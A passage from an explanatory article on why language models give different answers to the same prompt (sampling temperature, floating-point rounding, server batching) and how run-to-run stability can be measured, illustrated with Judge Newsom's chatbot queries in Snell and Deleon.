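# What drives a language model's answer, and how much it varies from run to run: methods and their use in law

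## What does it mean to say that something drove a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and some lawyers and judges now put legal questions to them. This use is complicated because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and the reasons it writes down may not be what produced the answer. Researchers have methods for tracing an answer to causes in the question, the model's internal workings, or the texts it learned from. They also have methods for measuring how much answers vary when the question stays the same. Both are needed, because a supposed cause matters only if its effect is larger than the variation produced by chance.

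Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal court of appeals, encountered this variation in a robbery case, *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a handgun at a convenience-store cashier during a robbery that lasted about a minute, and there was no sign that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. The court had to follow its earlier decisions, under which pointing the gun counted as physical restraint. Newsom accepted that result but thought the earlier decisions were wrong, and he wrote a separate concurring opinion about the phrase's *ordinary meaning*. This is what the phrase means to an ordinary speaker, and many US judges use that standard to read legal texts. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines "physically restrained" as a phrase, so he asked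 chatbots what it means.

ChatGPT and Claude gave him much the same definition. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter, dropped one of the first answer's two senses, and mentioned only handcuffs, whereas the first had also listed straps and restraining jackets. This unsettled him because a printed dictionary does not change between readings. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

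The new chats matter because Newsom had asked Claude the second time in the same conversation, as he admits in a footnote, so the model's input then included the first question and its answer. Only the thirty later answers are repeated *runs* in the strict sense, meaning complete answers generated from the same prompt (the text that the model receives) by the same model at the same settings.

As Newsom read them, all thirty definitions shared a core, which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or a device. They varied in length and in the number of examples. Newsom gave two answers to his own worry about this variation. The first is that chatbots have settings that deliberately add some chance to their wording. The second is that people's answers vary too. If you stopped millions of Americans in the street and asked them what the phrase means,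 they would not all use the same words, but their answers would share a core, which Newsom takes to be the ordinary meaning. He came to regard the variation as a virtue, because a model whose answers share a core but differ in detail resembles a population of speakers.

He got there by reading the answers side by side. He had no verdicts to count, because none of the thirty definitions addresses whether Deleon restrained the cashier, and he had deliberately not asked: he uses a chatbot as he uses a dictionary. But then somebody has to decide when two definitions are the same, and a difference that looks marginal on the page can be the one that matters in the case. Judge Rosenbaum, in her own concurrence, drew the line between physical restraint and restraint that is only psychological. Of the thirty answers in the appendix, one (Claude's tenth) contrasts physical restraint with verbal commands.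 A law clerk also put the question once to OpenAI's developer interface, with the chance setting at zero, and that answer excluded both verbal commands and "psychological tactics". Newsom wrote that it basically tracked ChatGPT's. For most purposes it does, though a defendant in Deleon's position would care a good deal about the extra clause. (How much ten runs per model could establish, even with verdicts to count, is a statistical question in its own right.)

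### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of processing stages, called *layers*. Each layer recomputes the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens before it, so that "cap" after "wooden" ends up with different numbers from "cap" after "salary". The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

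$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and at a temperature of 1 "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they give 0.60 and 0.40. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the program takes the most likely token every time. "Yes" should therefore appear on every run, but in practice some variation remains because of how computers carry out the arithmetic.

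The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Researchers mostly work with the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability, because logarithms turn that product into a sum. For example, two successive tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 have log-probabilities of −0.357 and −0.105. These add up to −0.462, which is the logarithm of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

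So Newsom's technical explanation is right in substance. He could not find out what temperature the chat products used, but inferred from their varying answers that it was above zero.

### The trampoline

The rest is easier to see with a yes-or-no question, and Newsom had already come across one in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2024, a few months before the robbery case. A family had hired James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, to set a trampoline at ground level in their yard. He dug a pit, put in drainage, built concrete-block retaining walls, topped them with a decorative wooden cap and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries that arose from his "landscaping", which the policy didn't define, and the insurer refused to defend him.

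The court never decided whether the job was landscaping. Snell had ticked "No" to a question on his insurance application about building recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, and the insurer won on that ground. While considering the question, Newsom had asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and got similar definitions. He then asked both whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT said yes. Bard said it depends on the definition, and that the installation counts if landscaping means any change to the visible features of land but not if it means planting and tending vegetation.

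Those two answers are awkward for Newsom's later argument based on a common core, since two models can agree on a definition and still disagree about the case. He would presumably reply that applying the definition is the judge's job. In the same opinion, he also suggested that a researcher might ask the trampoline question many times and note the percentage of yes answers. Critics did this with ChatGPT in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In 100 runs, they got 68 versions of yes, 18 of no, and 14 of "it could be, under certain conditions".

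From here on, the example is a simplified version with invented figures. A prompt gives the policy clause and the facts of Snell's job, leaves out the application form, and asks whether the insurance covers the claim. A model receives this prompt 20 times at the same settings and answers "covered" 14 times and "not covered" 6 times. Its *stability* on the question, the share of runs that give the most common answer, is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

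### One answer or the general lean

"What drove the answer?" can now mean two things. If the sixth run came out "covered" and the seventh "not covered", the difference came from the random draws, because both runs had the same prompt. When the model writes some reasoning before its verdict, the decisive draw may come early. A run that opens by defining landscaping as the care of plants is then likely to conclude "not covered", while one that opens with "altering the visible features of land" is likely to conclude "covered". Bard's answer in the trampoline case set out both lines of reasoning, but a sampled run usually follows one and never mentions the other.

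The other thing one might want to explain is the lean. Why does this model answer "covered" about 70% of the time, and not 20%? Here the prompt, the activations and the training texts are the right places to look, and a cause is something whose removal or alteration would shift the probability. For a sentence $s$ in the prompt, the effect is

$$\Delta(s) = P(\text{covered} \mid \text{full prompt}) - P(\text{covered} \mid \text{prompt without } s)$$

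*Ablation* means removing a part and measuring the change. *Attribution* means assigning such a measure to each possible cause. Suppose someone deletes the sentence about the decorative wooden cap and the model then answers "covered" in 8 runs out of 20 (also invented), down from 14. The estimated effect is 0.70 minus 0.40, or 0.30. But a second batch of 20 runs on the untouched prompt would probably not give exactly 14 either, so some, conceivably all, of that gap could be chance.

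Which reading matters depends on who is asking. A judge who queries a chatbot once and quotes the result has seen only one answer, not how the model tends to answer across repeated runs. Someone who wants to know whether courts should consult the model at all needs to know that tendency.

### Cause, stated reason, justification, confidence

Suppose one of the 14 runs answers "covered" and adds "because installing the trampoline alters the visible features of the yard". This is a stated reason, which the model generates token by token, by the same process as the verdict. It may or may not match what caused the verdict. Perhaps the word "landscaper" in the description of Snell mainly caused the lean toward "covered". In that case, the lean would drop sharply if the prompt called him a contractor, even if the stated reason stayed the same. We would need an experiment to find out.

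A legal justification is a reason that the law accepts as supporting the result, whatever caused anyone to write it down. Snell lost because of a box ticked on the insurance application. A model that answers "not covered" from a prompt without that form reaches the court's result, but the court's ground for it was not in the prompt. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because asking a chatbot for the meaning presupposes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it, whereas a judge would ordinarily consider competing definitions, weigh policy considerations and justify a choice among several plausible readings.

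The majority answer across runs also doesn't translate directly into a legal result. Sandgrund (2026) explains in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* that Colorado courts usually resolve an ambiguous term in favour of the policyholder. Under such a rule, 14 "not covered" answers in 20 runs might help Snell, but only if the split reflected real ambiguity among speakers, which is very uncertain.

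People use "confidence" to mean at least three different things: the probability that the model gives to a token, the share of runs that agree, and a rating such as "high" that the model writes when a user asks for one. Newsom had suggested asking for ratings, and he hoped that his ten runs per model would show how "confident" each model was. None of the three is the probability that the answer is correct. A model can answer "covered" 20 times out of 20 and be wrong every time. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) take the probability of the first output token, "yes" or "no", as a model's judgment on an insurance question, but they explicitly decline to treat it as the model's confidence in that judgment.

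### Variation between runs, wordings and models

The 14–6 split is *run-to-run variance*, which is variation among answers when the prompt, model and settings stay fixed. *Wording sensitivity* is variation among answers when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Newsom never rephrased his question in the robbery case, so his thirty answers don't measure wording sensitivity. They do show differences between models. All ten of Gemini's answers open with the same sentence, unlike Claude's or ChatGPT's, and anyone who pooled the thirty answers would mistake some of that difference for chance.

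Purushothama and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. They put 138 insurance scenarios, each in nine forms, to GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download. They changed "Is John covered by the insurance, yes or no?" to "no or yes?", to a choice between two lettered options, and to the same options in reverse order. These slight changes could lead a model to a quite different conclusion. They measured the first token's probability directly, without sampling any answers, so random sampling cannot account for the result.

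In everyday use, a chatbot's answers can vary for several reasons at once. Sandgrund asked chatbots about Wilderness Frisbee, an obscure game, dozens of times over nearly three years and never got the same response twice. The fabrications grew worse until June 2026, when three leading models suddenly gave accurate and consistent answers. Companies replaced their models repeatedly over that period, so his record cannot separate chance from changes of model. The critics in The Volokh Conspiracy got ChatGPT to switch from yes to no on the trampoline by telling it that its first answer was incorrect and asking again. Their objection changed the input, much as Newsom's first exchange with Claude had changed his, so the switch is not run-to-run variance.

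These distinctions bear on Newsom's analogy with human speech. He needs the variation between runs of one model to stand in for the variation between speakers, and the same critics reply that a hundred answers from one model are one opinion, not data from many people. That objection seems too strong as stated, because developers train a model on the writing of a great many people, and its probabilities could in principle mirror the spread of their usage. We can check whether they do, because an earlier survey put the same 138 scenarios to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. Purushothama and colleagues found that the models' judgments correlated at best moderately with the respondents'. Those models are all at least a year old now, so the result may not hold for current ones.

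## Why does the same prompt get different answers?

Deliberate randomness probably accounts for most of the variation among Newsom's thirty definitions. His law clerk ran a query at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, but ran it only once. A second run might still have produced a different answer for other reasons.

### Chance added on purpose

A computer's random draws usually come from a procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence of numbers that only look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so someone who controls the seed could in principle reproduce a sampled answer word for word, even at a high temperature. According to the blogger zansara, OpenAI documents a seed setting for developers but promises only a best effort at repeatable output. At temperature zero the seed makes no difference, because nothing is drawn at random.

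The effect of temperature varies by model. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) compared how often models gave the same output to the same input at several temperatures. For Mistral Large, the rate fell from 0.973 at temperature zero to 0.828 at 1.5 in one task, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another, while the rates for OpenAI's GPT models changed little. The rates at temperature zero are puzzling because they should be exactly 1.

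### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The numbers 1230 and 23.4 both fit, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

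Every addition can round in this way, so the order of the additions affects the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. On the left, the machine first adds 0.1 to a number with 21 digits before the decimal point. The 0.1 is lost to rounding, so subtracting the large number leaves zero. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

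Language models usually work with far fewer digits than that. A common format, BF16, uses 16 binary digits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. In FP32, which has twice as many binary digits, both orders give the same result.

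A model computes its score for the next token through a huge number of such sums across many layers, so small discrepancies can build up. These usually don't change the answer, because one token is well ahead of the others, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question twice at temperature zero on different hardware set-ups. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, rounding alone had removed that lead of almost six percentage points, and the program wrote "have", which had 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

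*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Part of this pattern comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by roughly $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is a quarter of the score change at $p = 0.5$ and about a hundredth at $p = 0.99$. Because the noise changes the probabilities, it also affects runs above temperature zero, where it slightly shifts the odds of each draw.

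Once one token differs, the texts diverge, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then on a server handling several at once, and compared the two texts for each request token by token. Typically, the first few hundred tokens were identical, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. In the trampoline example, such a mismatch could determine which definition of landscaping the answer starts from.

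### Who else is using the server

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, but it doesn't explain why that order would change when the prompt, the model and the machine are all the same. The usual explanation is concurrency. Models run on GPUs, which are chips with many processors working at the same time. If each processor added its share to a common total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which processor finished first.

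Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. The computation that takes a language model from a prompt to its next-token scores normally contains no operations that add numbers in order of arrival, though such operations exist. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last digit. It quotes Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, as an example of the mistaken view. The criticism does not undermine their measurements, because they deliberately varied the hardware and the number of requests processed together.

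The lab blames the second factor. A provider's server collects requests from many users into a *batch* and processes them together, and the size of the batch changes with the load. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest way to divide it depends on how much there is.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a request requires the sum of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the chip has two processors. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep both processors busy. One computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the total is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, there is already enough work for both processors, so each handles whole requests and computes each total as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two totals are mathematically equal, but the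 chip's results can differ in their last digits.

The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs. But a user can't reproduce that set, because it includes whatever everyone else was asking at the time. Those other requests affect the answer only through the size and shape of the batch, which affect the order of the sums, and their text doesn't enter the answer. Ten runs in one quiet minute may therefore understate how much the answers vary over a working week.

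To test how much this matters, the lab then gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

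Judged by exact text, stability here is 7.8%. The answers first diverge where some say Queens and others say New York City, which don't conflict because Queens is part of New York City. The lab tested one prompt on one model and counted distinct texts, not distinct claims. The experiment shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same words. Measuring how often a legal verdict changes under the same conditions would require tests on legal prompts.

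### What repeatability costs

To fix this, the lab rewrote the kernels to add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It calls these kernels *batch-invariant*. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, which strongly supports the diagnosis.

Deterministic serving is slower. On a smaller Qwen model, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved kernel took 42. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program, that built on the lab's work. Such modes can slow down everyone on a shared server. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and only one needed a repeatable answer, total output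 fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, because the slower kernels had to process the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. These slowdowns are probably why providers don't make deterministic modes the default.

Both groups have faster alternatives. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text the fast way, recheck it in fixed-size blocks, and go back to the last matching token when a check fails. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back, and it skips the check for requests that don't need repeatability. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself, then pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the answers are being written. Their system handled 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. It wastes most of its computation when only a few requests are active, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot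 with one user but a good one for a researcher who wants to run a legal question thousands of times.

Another option is to keep more digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32, which keeps more digits. That model was a *reasoning model*, one that writes a long *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, before its final answer. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32. The two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points. Near-ties have more chances to occur in long reasoning, and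 the reasoning models also had smaller gaps between their top two tokens.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of answers that diverge below 3.4%. They deliberately changed the hardware, so their figures don't estimate how much answers would vary if a user ran the same prompt twice on one service.

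Even in a deterministic mode, a model's results can vary from run to run. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard in *Vosti*. For a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same state of the random generator must give scores that are identical to the last binary digit, however the server does the work. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3, all four failed some comparisons of every type. One vLLM configuration matched on 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and on none of 90 when the server cut the prompt into pieces of different sizes. Their own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they back it with a machine-checked proof. A mismatch in the last digit of a score usually doesn't change the words of the answer, but a lawyer who reads "deterministic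 mode" in an expert's report should still ask for which model and under what conditions anyone checked it.

The answer can also depend on the chip. Zhao and colleagues explicitly don't promise the same output on different hardware or with different software versions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the Thinking Machines kernels have the same limit. It presents ReproFuse, a system that aims to produce identical results on different types of GPU by doing all the arithmetic with one standardised operation. Without such a system, an opposing expert who reruns a prompt two years later on newer chips may get a different text, even if both sides acted in good faith.

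### Background temperature

Users of a commercial model can't inspect its kernels, but they can measure how much its answers vary at temperature zero. Atil and colleagues did so for several models in 2025 and found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs on the same input. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, turn such observations into a single number. A system's *background temperature* is the setting at which an ideal system, free of hidden noise, would vary as much as the real one does at zero:

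$$T_{\text{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\,T_n(I)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ stands for the conditions on the server, such as load, batch size and type of chip. $T_n(I)$ is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over the conditions that occur.

No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used a small model on their own machine as a reference. They asked it 200 general-knowledge questions, 32 times each, at many temperatures from 0 to 1. For each question, they recorded the share of runs that produced the most common text. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero, and found that its shares were closest to the reference model's at a temperature of 0.05. A second reference model gave 0.10, so they report the average, 0.075. Using only 30 questions per model, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015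 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The effect of a background temperature as small as 0.05 depends on how close the candidate tokens' probabilities are. In the earlier example, with "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3, it would produce "no" about once in 23 million draws. If the probabilities were 0.505 and 0.495, the less likely token would appear about 40% of the time. Hidden randomness of this size therefore has almost no effect on most tokens, but it can change the few where the top candidates are nearly tied.

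The estimates are rough. Two measures gave estimates for the same model that differed by a factor of two, and all four models are old. Messina and Scotta also cut every answer off at 32 tokens. In the Feynman experiment the first difference came at token 103, so the same limit would have made that model look perfectly stable. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 may mean little more than that its answers were too short to diverge. Measuring and reporting such estimates seems sound, but a lawyer would want the figure for answers as long as a legal analysis.

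### Changes that the user cannot see

Everything so far concerns a fixed prompt and a fixed model, but a person using a chatbot can't be sure of either. The company may replace the model without changing the product's name. OpenAI's interface for developers can return a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters the set-up on which the model runs, as zansara explains. Someone who logs the code can at least see when two answers came from different set-ups.

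The model also receives more text than the user typed. Chat products commonly add text before the question, such as today's date or instructions about tone and when to refuse. The company can edit this text at any time. If the product searches the web or a document collection, it adds the results to the prompt, and those results may be different tomorrow. Asked about Snell's trampoline, such a product might retrieve the Eleventh Circuit's opinion one day and an insurer's glossary the next. It could report that Snell lost if it found the opinion, but answer "covered" if it had only a definition from the glossary to reason from.

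To the user, all of this looks exactly like run-to-run variance.

### What a user can hold fixed

In a chat window, a user controls the wording, can open a new chat, and can often choose the model and switch off web search. A developer using a programming interface can usually also choose a particular version of the model, write the standing instructions, and set the temperature where the model allows it. Neither controls the batch size, the kernels or the chips. To control those, one has to run an open model on one's own hardware.

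Some reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested its other conditions at three temperatures but couldn't do so for OpenAI's o1, which didn't allow users to change the setting in October 2024. These restrictions differ between models and change over time, so anyone who reports a test "at temperature zero" should confirm that the model accepted the setting. Where the temperature is fixed, a user can only repeat the question and measure how much the answers vary.

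A temperature of zero is not always the best choice, even where it is available. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that it made models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly when they answered questions about very long documents. The effect was negligible at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which is roughly 100,000 words and a length that a case file can easily reach, nearly every model with this problem had it most often at zero and least often at 1.

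Suppose a lawyer uses an open model, a fixed version, a verified deterministic mode and a single machine, and the trampoline prompt returns "covered" 1,000 times out of 1,000. Moving a comma in the description of the retaining walls could still change the answer to "not covered", which the model would then return just as consistently. The moved comma changes the sequence of tokens, and the activations of every token after that point can change by much more than a rounding error. The guarantee that Qin and colleagues define applies only to identical prompts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) lists the framing of a prompt as a source of instability separate from sampling and hardware. The reordered insurance questions in Purushothama and colleagues' study had such an effect without any sampling.

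## How is variation across runs measured, and how many runs are enough?

Stability, which was 14/20 or 70% for the trampoline prompt, is probably the easiest measure to explain to a court. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) also uses it. It can sound better than it is because, with two possible verdicts, it can't fall below 50%. A stability of 70% is therefore closer to the minimum than to full agreement.

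Statisticians usually work with the *variance*. Count "covered" as 1 and "not covered" as 0, and let $p$ be the probability of "covered". The variance of a single run is then

$$p(1-p) = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$$

The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is zero if every run gives the same verdict and 0.25 if the verdicts split evenly. Its advantage over stability figures is that variances from separate sources add up to a total.

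The chance that two runs agree is more intuitive. Both runs answer "covered" with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and "not covered" with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. If Snell's lawyer and the insurer's lawyer each asked the model once, they would get opposite answers 42% of the time.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the next answer is, and it works for any number of possible answers:

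$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. The trampoline verdicts have an entropy of 0.88 bits, where 0 means the verdicts all agree and 1 means an even split between two answers. The 100 runs in The Volokh Conspiracy, which split 68–18–14 between yes, no and hedged answers, have an entropy of 1.22 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three answers. Dropping the 14 hedged answers would raise the reported stability from 68% to 79%, so a researcher should decide how to treat them before counting. Refusals raise the same problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the variance as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question, because otherwise a model that always refused would look perfectly stable.

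When there are only two possible verdicts, all these measures depend only on $p$ and rank any two prompts in the same order. But they can make the same data look much more or less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which a system succeeds at a task, so a 14–6 split scores 0.16.

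Small samples also make a model look steadier than it is. If a model's verdicts were truly split 50–50, one verdict would usually lead by chance, so the measured stability (the share of runs giving the more common verdict) would average 59% over 20 runs and 69% over 5. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with that many runs their formula gives an average of 0.2 for a task whose true score is zero.

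### Same words or same answer

All of this assumes that someone has already turned each answer into a verdict. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much that step matters. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero. They then calculated two agreement rates: the share of questions on which all ten texts were identical, character for character, and the share on which all ten *parsed* answers (the options a program extracted from the texts) were identical. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" differ as texts but agree once parsed.

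The two rates can differ widely. When GPT-4o had to pick out humorous edits of band and film names, it never produced ten identical texts for any question, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of them. On college mathematics, the text rate was again zero, and the answer rate was only 50%. Changes in a model's wording from run to run are therefore a poor guide to whether its answers change. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the difference between the two rates matters for any model.

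The same data show that an average can hide how consistently a model answers each question. GPT-4o's median accuracy on the mathematics questions was 69%. It was right in every run on 44% of the questions and in at least one run on 88%. Its answers agreed across all ten runs on 50% of the questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer ten times on about 6%.

Parsing can also go wrong. Atil and colleagues admit that their program relied on many hard-coded rules. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme let the models reason at length about a dispute, then asked in a second request which party should prevail. This makes the verdict easy to read, though the second request could add a little variation.

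When an answer has no option to extract, as with some definitions and legal analyses, researchers use *semantic entropy*, which measures variation in meaning instead of wording. They sample several answers to the same prompt, group answers that imply each other, and calculate entropy from each group's share of the answers. Suppose 20 runs produce 20 differently worded definitions of "landscaping." The entropy over texts is 4.3 bits, the highest possible for 20 answers. If 14 of the definitions mean changing the visible features of land and 6 mean planting and tending vegetation, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

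The result depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning, which researchers often leave to another language model. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that outputs differed as text about 1% to 7% of the time, but over 99% counted as the same when a language model compared their meanings. Those were data-processing tasks, and legal definitions are harder to group. For example, one of Judge Newsom's ten Claude answers in *Deleon* contrasts physical restraint with verbal commands. Grouping it with the other nine gives a semantic entropy of zero, while putting it in its own group gives 0.47 bits. The second grouping suits that case better, but a general-purpose model would quite possibly choose the first.

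### What a small number of runs can show

Suppose all 20 trampoline runs had come out "covered". It would be tempting to call the model stable on this question, but a rare "not covered" could easily have failed to turn up. Let $q$ be the *flip rate*, the probability that a single run gives the minority verdict. The chance of seeing no flip in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the highest flip rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

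$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 20 runs produce no flips, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true flip rate is about 14%, because at any higher rate, 20 runs without a flip would occur less than 5% of the time. For $n$ runs without a flip, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

| Runs, all with the same verdict | Highest flip rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a true 5% minority verdict |
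|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 0 |

The right-hand column matters for any study that counts "unstable questions". Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of 20 runs gives the other verdict. If a model gives the minority verdict on a question 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 runs will agree and the question will be counted as stable. With 5 runs the chance is 77%, and with 100 it is almost zero. The same model on the same questions therefore gets a higher count of unstable questions when the researcher does more runs, so two counts are comparable only if both studies used the same number of runs. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions with a stability just under 100%, and there were probably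 more of this kind among the questions that never flipped. The agreement rates that Atil and colleagues report have the same weakness, because ten runs are less likely to be unanimous than five.

The 14–6 split is also less informative than it looks. The usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{20}} \approx 0.20$$

That puts the true share of "covered" between 50% and 90%, and an exact calculation gives 46% to 88%. A model equally likely to give either answer would produce a split of 14–6 or wider, in either direction, in about 12% of batches of 20 runs. So these 20 runs don't firmly establish that the model leans toward coverage. Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take about 80 runs, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 320, because halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

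The number of runs needed therefore depends on the claim. Two runs with opposite verdicts prove that a model can flip. Twenty runs are enough to tell a heavily one-sided question from an evenly split one. Telling a court that a model "always" gives an answer requires hundreds of runs, and the claim should still include the highest flip rate consistent with the results.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Asking again in the same conversation, as Newsom first did with Claude, breaks that assumption. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed each question with "Think again" nine times. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they repeated 500 of the questions without such a prompt, accuracy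 changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the fall probably came from the pressure to reconsider. Using a new chat for each run solves this problem. Spreading the runs over several days costs nothing extra and samples different server loads.

### Splitting the variation between runs and wordings

So far the wording has stayed fixed. Suppose a researcher now writes two versions of the trampoline prompt that mean the same thing, and runs each many times. Version A gives "covered" in 90% of runs and version B in 50%. Across both, "covered" appears 70% of the time and the variance is 0.21, exactly as before. The *law of total variance* splits this figure into two parts:

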